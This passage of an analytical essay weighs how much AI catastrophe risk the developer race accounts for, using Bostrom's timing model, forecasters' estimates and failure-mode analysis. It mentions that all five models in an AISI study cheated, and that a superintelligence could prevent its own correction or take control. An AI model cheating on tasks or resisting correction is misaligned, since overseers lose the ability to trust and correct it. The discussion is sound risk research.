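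The estimate weakens the claim that slowing down means losing, but it is most reassuring about holding back releases, which need not slow research inside the companies. Holding back releases would also do less to preserve the gap if Chinese researchers learn mainly from published ideas and their own experiments. The size of the gap is also uncertain. Raschka estimated a gap of only about three months for public models, which would leave less room for mistakes.

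### The cost of delay

About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from diseases and old age that a superintelligence might be able to cure. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building one to having risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. Although his 2014 book helped start the worry about AI races, he concludes that quite large risks may be worth taking.

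The simplest version of his model compares building superintelligence now with never building it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect to live another 1,400 years or so. If the chance that it kills everyone immediately is *x*, building it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below about 97%. If superintelligence extended the remaining 40 years only to 60, the limit would fall to 33%.

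The 97% figure leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer, so it is not advice to accept such a risk. When Bostrom includes this option, the best delay in most cases ranges from nothing to several years, and is longest when safety research progresses slowly but steadily. He expects researchers to learn fastest once they can study the finished system, so he often favours moving quickly to AGI and then pausing for some months or a few years, depending on test results, before using it widely.

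His model probably exaggerates the harm of short delays. It assumes that everyone has a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year, which would mean about 200 million deaths in the first year. The actual number is about 62 million, because most people alive today are not yet old. Suppose superintelligence has a 20% chance of killing everyone. Waiting a year would be worthwhile if it lowered that risk to below about 18% using the model's death rate, or below about 19.4% using the actual rate.

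Even with the higher death rate, this way of counting can strongly favour slowing the race. In Gan's main scenario, a common rule would make the takeoff 51 months longer and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6%. About 10% of the people alive today would die during the extra wait. But if every catastrophe killed everyone, a person alive today would still have about an 85% chance of living to benefit, up from 25%. Bostrom's argument supports moving fast only if delay adds little safety.

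Competition also makes the timing Bostrom recommends harder to follow. A company that has just built AGI would have to leave it mostly unused while its rivals caught up. Bostrom thinks this pause may be easier to control than the pace of development before it, which depends on intense competition, but a rival a few months behind would make the pause hard to sustain. He also lists ways a pause could backfire. For example, a national security exemption could move AI work into the military, and a pause that came too early could make people unwilling to accept a later one.

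The value judgments matter as much as the figures. Bostrom counts only people already alive. For anyone who also cares about future generations, extinction is a far greater loss than a few years' delay, and his own 2003 work showed that very long delays could be justified on that view. Many people would also refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it, and including such preferences in the model favours more caution. The old and the sick gain most from moving quickly, while the young have more time to wait. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom, who at 58 is one of the existing people the calculation is meant to serve, finds the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances.

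### What has happened so far

| Question | One prediction | Opposing prediction | Observed by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does AI spread slowly where mistakes are costly? | Yes, because organisations are cautious | No, because the boldest users set the pace | It is spreading through American critical infrastructure faster than the safeguards |
| Can AI speed up its own development? | Only gradually, because open-ended research is hard | Yes, and small leads could then grow | Agents do a growing share of company research, but reviewers rejected papers they wrote alone |
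| What do close rivals do? | Expose and contain each other's failures | Take fewer precautions | Some of each: Anthropic found its own incidents after OpenAI's disclosure, but had dropped its promise to pause, citing competitors |
| Does one developer pull away? | No, competition keeps power divided | Yes, once AI improves itself | Not yet: three American companies are close, and Chinese open-weight models trail by months |
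| Would China overtake if the United States slowed down? | Yes, because China would keep going | Probably not, because China learns from American models | Untested: OpenAI's two pauses lasted less than four weeks in total |
| When does extra time help safety most? | Before AGI, while the danger is still low | Just after AGI, when researchers can study it | Untested, though OpenAI's 11-day pause did uncover unknown software flaws |

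## How much of the risk the race accounts for

Suppose every AI developer had to obey a common rule, a limit on speed that binds them all at once. Any risk that disappeared under the rule would be due to the race. The race's share of the risk is therefore

(*P*<sub>race</sub> − *P*<sub>rule</sub>) / *P*<sub>race</sub>

where *P*<sub>race</sub> is the chance of catastrophe if developers keep competing and *P*<sub>rule</sub> is the chance under the common rule.

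The share depends heavily on how hard alignment is, because a speed limit gives developers more time and they may or may not be able to use it. The table shows three cases, with invented figures for a catastrophe through loss of control:

| Case | Racing | Common rule | Race's share | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent on safety works well | 30% | 6% | 80% | 24 points |
| Alignment is too hard for anyone | 95% | 90% | 5% | 5 points |
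| Alignment is easy | 1% | 0.8% | 20% | 0.2 points |

The race clearly drives risk if developers can fix most faults but need longer than competition allows. It adds little risk if alignment is so hard that careful developers fail almost as often as hurried ones, or so easy that even hurried developers succeed. In the easy case, the race could still account for a large share of the risk. For example, ending it might cut the risk from 1% to 0.2%, but that is a reduction of less than one percentage point. These figures leave out the risk that rivalry causes a war over AI, which could happen even if the AI works perfectly.

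Most people are unsure which of the three cases is real. Someone who gives them probabilities of 40%, 20% and 40% should expect a 31% chance of catastrophe with racing and 21% under the rule, so the race accounts for about a third of the risk. Nine tenths of the reduction comes from the first case. If this person becomes more pessimistic and shifts to 30%, 40% and 30%, the chance of catastrophe with racing rises to 47%, but the race's share of it falls to 20%. A high estimate of the danger from AI is therefore not evidence that competition causes most of it.

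### If a lone developer would fail too

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, whoever built it. Developers train AI systems instead of designing them piece by piece, so they can't choose exactly what goals the systems end up with. They can correct a weak AI after it misbehaves, but a superintelligence could prevent them from correcting it. Even a company with no rivals would therefore have to succeed on the first try, using methods it had tested only on weaker systems.

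One reply is that developers could align AI in steps, using a model that is still under control to help align a slightly stronger successor, then repeating the process. This would make extra time near the end of a takeoff especially valuable, but it requires models that do the work without cheating, and all five models in AISI's cheating study cheated. The study also linked differences in cheating to how companies trained their models, so developers currently have some influence over the problem. The main dispute is whether they would keep that influence with far more capable systems.

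Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop the development of superintelligence rather than slow it down. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) likewise argues that halting the race would take coordination among all the relevant companies and governments. If a halt cut the 95% risk in the table to 10%, and competition were the only obstacle to a halt, the race would account for 89% of the risk even though alignment was too hard for anyone to solve. But a monopolist who didn't believe in the danger would also keep building, so disbelief might account for some of that share.

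### Estimates for a faster and a slower world

Few forecasters have estimated both probabilities the calculation needs. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives an example with three leading American companies and an 18-month takeoff. If the companies go at full speed, the chance of an irreversible AI takeover is 75%. It falls to about 40% if the government caps the risk and outside assessors review each company's safety case, an argument backed by evidence that its work is safe enough. By these figures, the race among the companies accounts for (75 − 40) / 75, or about 47%, of the risk.

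The forecasters chose the numbers "for the sake of example" and said they were highly uncertain about how hard alignment is. The 47% could also overstate the race's share of the risk, because safety cases would encourage companies to withdraw misbehaving models and use safer designs, so some of the improvement might not come from going slower. But it could instead be an understatement, since the companies would still have to stay ahead of China, and ending that contest too might reduce the risk further.

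Even the 40% figure would mean each company ran a risk of about 1% a month. For comparison, the project notes that American regulators allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per aircraft flight hour. The project also found it hard to define the moment of irreversible takeover. Possible thresholds include a chief executive losing the ability to turn off the company's own data centre and the deaths of a billion people.

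Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, put the risk of an AI takeover at 7% in the most favourable of five situations, with strong international cooperation, and at 75% in the worst, where almost nobody works on safety. The difference is 91% of the risk in the worst situation. But the two situations differ in safety effort as well as speed, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the race.

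Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) offers the closest survey evidence. In May and June, the institute asked experts how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median estimate was 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. If racing explained the entire difference in speed, it would account for 80% of the risk under rapid progress.

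However, AI in the slow scenario is only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work. The experts were therefore comparing weaker AI with stronger AI, rather than the same AI developed carefully or hastily. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves policy and society less time to adapt. Their agreement supports the idea that haste is dangerous, but doesn't show how much of the danger comes from competition.

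### Estimates of the total risk

Other forecasts estimate only the total risk. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median of 1,321 answers was 5%, but the middle 90% ranged from 0 to 70% (Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). According to Globaia's *How It Could Go*, the median doubled to 10% in the latest survey, of 1,580 researchers. That survey took place in December 2024, before the incidents of 2026.

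Forecasting tournaments often compare experts with superforecasters, people who have predicted short-term events unusually well. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the chance of extinction through AI by 2100 at 0.38% and AI experts put it at 3%. The gap was far wider in a smaller project with 22 people chosen because they disagreed, which the Forecasting Research Institute describes in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The worried experts gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%.

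Individual researchers have given some of the highest figures. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is for extinction within a decade. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who put the risk of extinction at about 50%. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a leading safety researcher, warned in September of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" but gave no number.

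| Who | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No date | 5% (median) |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No date | 10% (median) |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction through AI | By 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction through AI | By 2100 | 3% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | Extinction | Within a decade | Above 10% |
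| Irving | Extinction | No date | About 50% |
| Williams, 2026 | Extinction, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | Within three years | 70% |

These numbers cover different outcomes and periods, so averaging them would be meaningless. Williams's estimate is the only one in the table that assumes no coordinated slowdown. Calculating the race's share of the risk would also require a matching estimate for a world with a coordinated slowdown.

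### Why the numbers are weak evidence

Nobody can check forecasts of human extinction against thousands of past cases, as weather forecasters can with theirs. Accuracy on short-term questions doesn't show whose long-term forecasts to trust either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examined 38 questions from the 2022 tournament whose answers are now known. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and accuracy had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risk. Superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than experts did. They gave only a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad as soon as it did, in July 2025, while experts gave 8.6%. This is a reason to distrust low risk estimates that depend on slow AI progress, but it doesn't show that high estimates are right.

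The choice of respondents can also change the answer substantially. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event gave an average answer of 50.5% beforehand, while AI researchers had given an average of 16.2% on nearly the same question. People worried about AI were presumably more likely to attend.

Worried researchers may also be more likely to answer a survey. In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), Christiano gave a hypothetical example in which they were three times as likely to respond. The proportion of researchers who see a 10% risk would then be about 20%, not the 40% in the results. AI Impacts, which runs the survey, argues in its *FAQ* that people underestimate how robust its methods are because of misunderstandings.

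The wording of a question also affects forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that two ways of asking when AI would be able to do people's jobs produced median dates more than 69 years apart.

Estimates may agree only because they share a source. Kauk put the researchers' question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and their answers varied far less than people's did. The models' explanations often mentioned experts or surveys, and Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating their training data. People who work on AI risk also read one another's estimates. Gan's calculation, for instance, starts from the AI Futures Project's 75%, so it can't confirm that figure.

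Some forecasters estimate the risk of a catastrophe by dividing it into steps and multiplying the probabilities of each step. Bates objects in *Dissolving AI Risk* that the uncertainty around each step matters as much as the central estimate. Suppose a catastrophe needs three steps, and each has a true probability of either 10% or 90%, which seem equally likely. Using the average of 50% for each step gives a total risk of 12.5%. But if the steps are unrelated, there is a 50% chance that the true risk is below 1%, and a one-in-eight chance that it is about 73%.

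Multiplying the probabilities of the three steps can also make the total too low. If the steps are all likely or unlikely together, perhaps because they all depend on how hard alignment is, the average risk is 36.5%, nearly three times the original answer. Leaving out other routes to disaster also makes the total too low, while leaving out a step at which people could still stop the disaster makes it too high.

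### Competition as an influence on other causes

When Kauk asked the language models to choose one main cause of an AI catastrophe, 88% of the answers were loss of control and only 10% were the race. The race could still account for more than 10% of the risk, because it can lead to loss of control. A company might test an AI too little because a rival is about to launch, and then lose control of it. Both causes would contribute to that catastrophe, but the models could choose only one.

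Lists of risks have the same problem. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Those chances add up to at least 180%, so the risks must overlap, and the figure for competitive dynamics can't be a separate share of the total risk.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* offers a better way to count. Its failure-mode analysis, which traces how a disaster could develop and which safeguards would have to fail, treats competition mainly as an influence on other steps, including how well companies test a model, what it has access to and whether they will coordinate to intervene. The paper gives no probability of extinction, but invented figures can show how its approach would work:

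| Step | Common rule | Racing |
|---|---|---|
| A new model has a dangerous fault | 20% | 20% |
| Tests miss it | 50% | 70% |
| The model has enough access to do great harm | 40% | 60% |
| People fail to stop it in time | 50% | 60% |
| All four | 2% | 5% |

The race accounts for about 60% of the risk here, although it isn't one of the steps and doesn't make the original fault more likely. If alignment were so hard that every model had the fault, every test missed it and nobody could stop it, racing could add risk only by giving models more access.

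The approach requires evidence for each difference between the columns. A company might give its agents too much access because the agents save money, even if it had no rivals. The paper also notes that liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable products can counteract competitive pressure. If customers demanded better testing, for example, tests might miss fewer faults under competition than under a monopoly.

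### Observations that would change the estimate

The estimate of how much risk the race accounts for should rise if there is evidence that extra time makes AI safer. For example, developers might use a pause to find a serious alignment fault that ordinary testing had missed, fix it, and see the fix hold in the next, stronger model. OpenAI's September pause doesn't quite qualify, because the flaws developers are known to have found were in software security. The estimate should also rise if investigators find that companies gave AI agents more access, or ignored warnings about the agents, because a rival was about to launch.

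The share of risk attributed to the race should fall if alignment looks either very hard or easy. If the same faults kept returning in stronger models despite years of unhurried work, alignment would look too hard for a modest delay to help. It would look easy if companies routinely removed such faults on their normal schedules and the fixes lasted. The share should also fall if developers without close rivals had as many serious incidents as competing developers with equally capable models.

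A company could test the value of extra time by planting 20 hidden faults in a model, then giving one team the usual few weeks to find and repair them and an equally skilled team six months. If the teams fixed 8 and 18 faults, the extra time would clearly be valuable. If they fixed 8 and 9, a common rule would probably achieve much less, at least with present methods. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, and a much more capable model might hide its own, so a good result would be only modest evidence about superintelligence.
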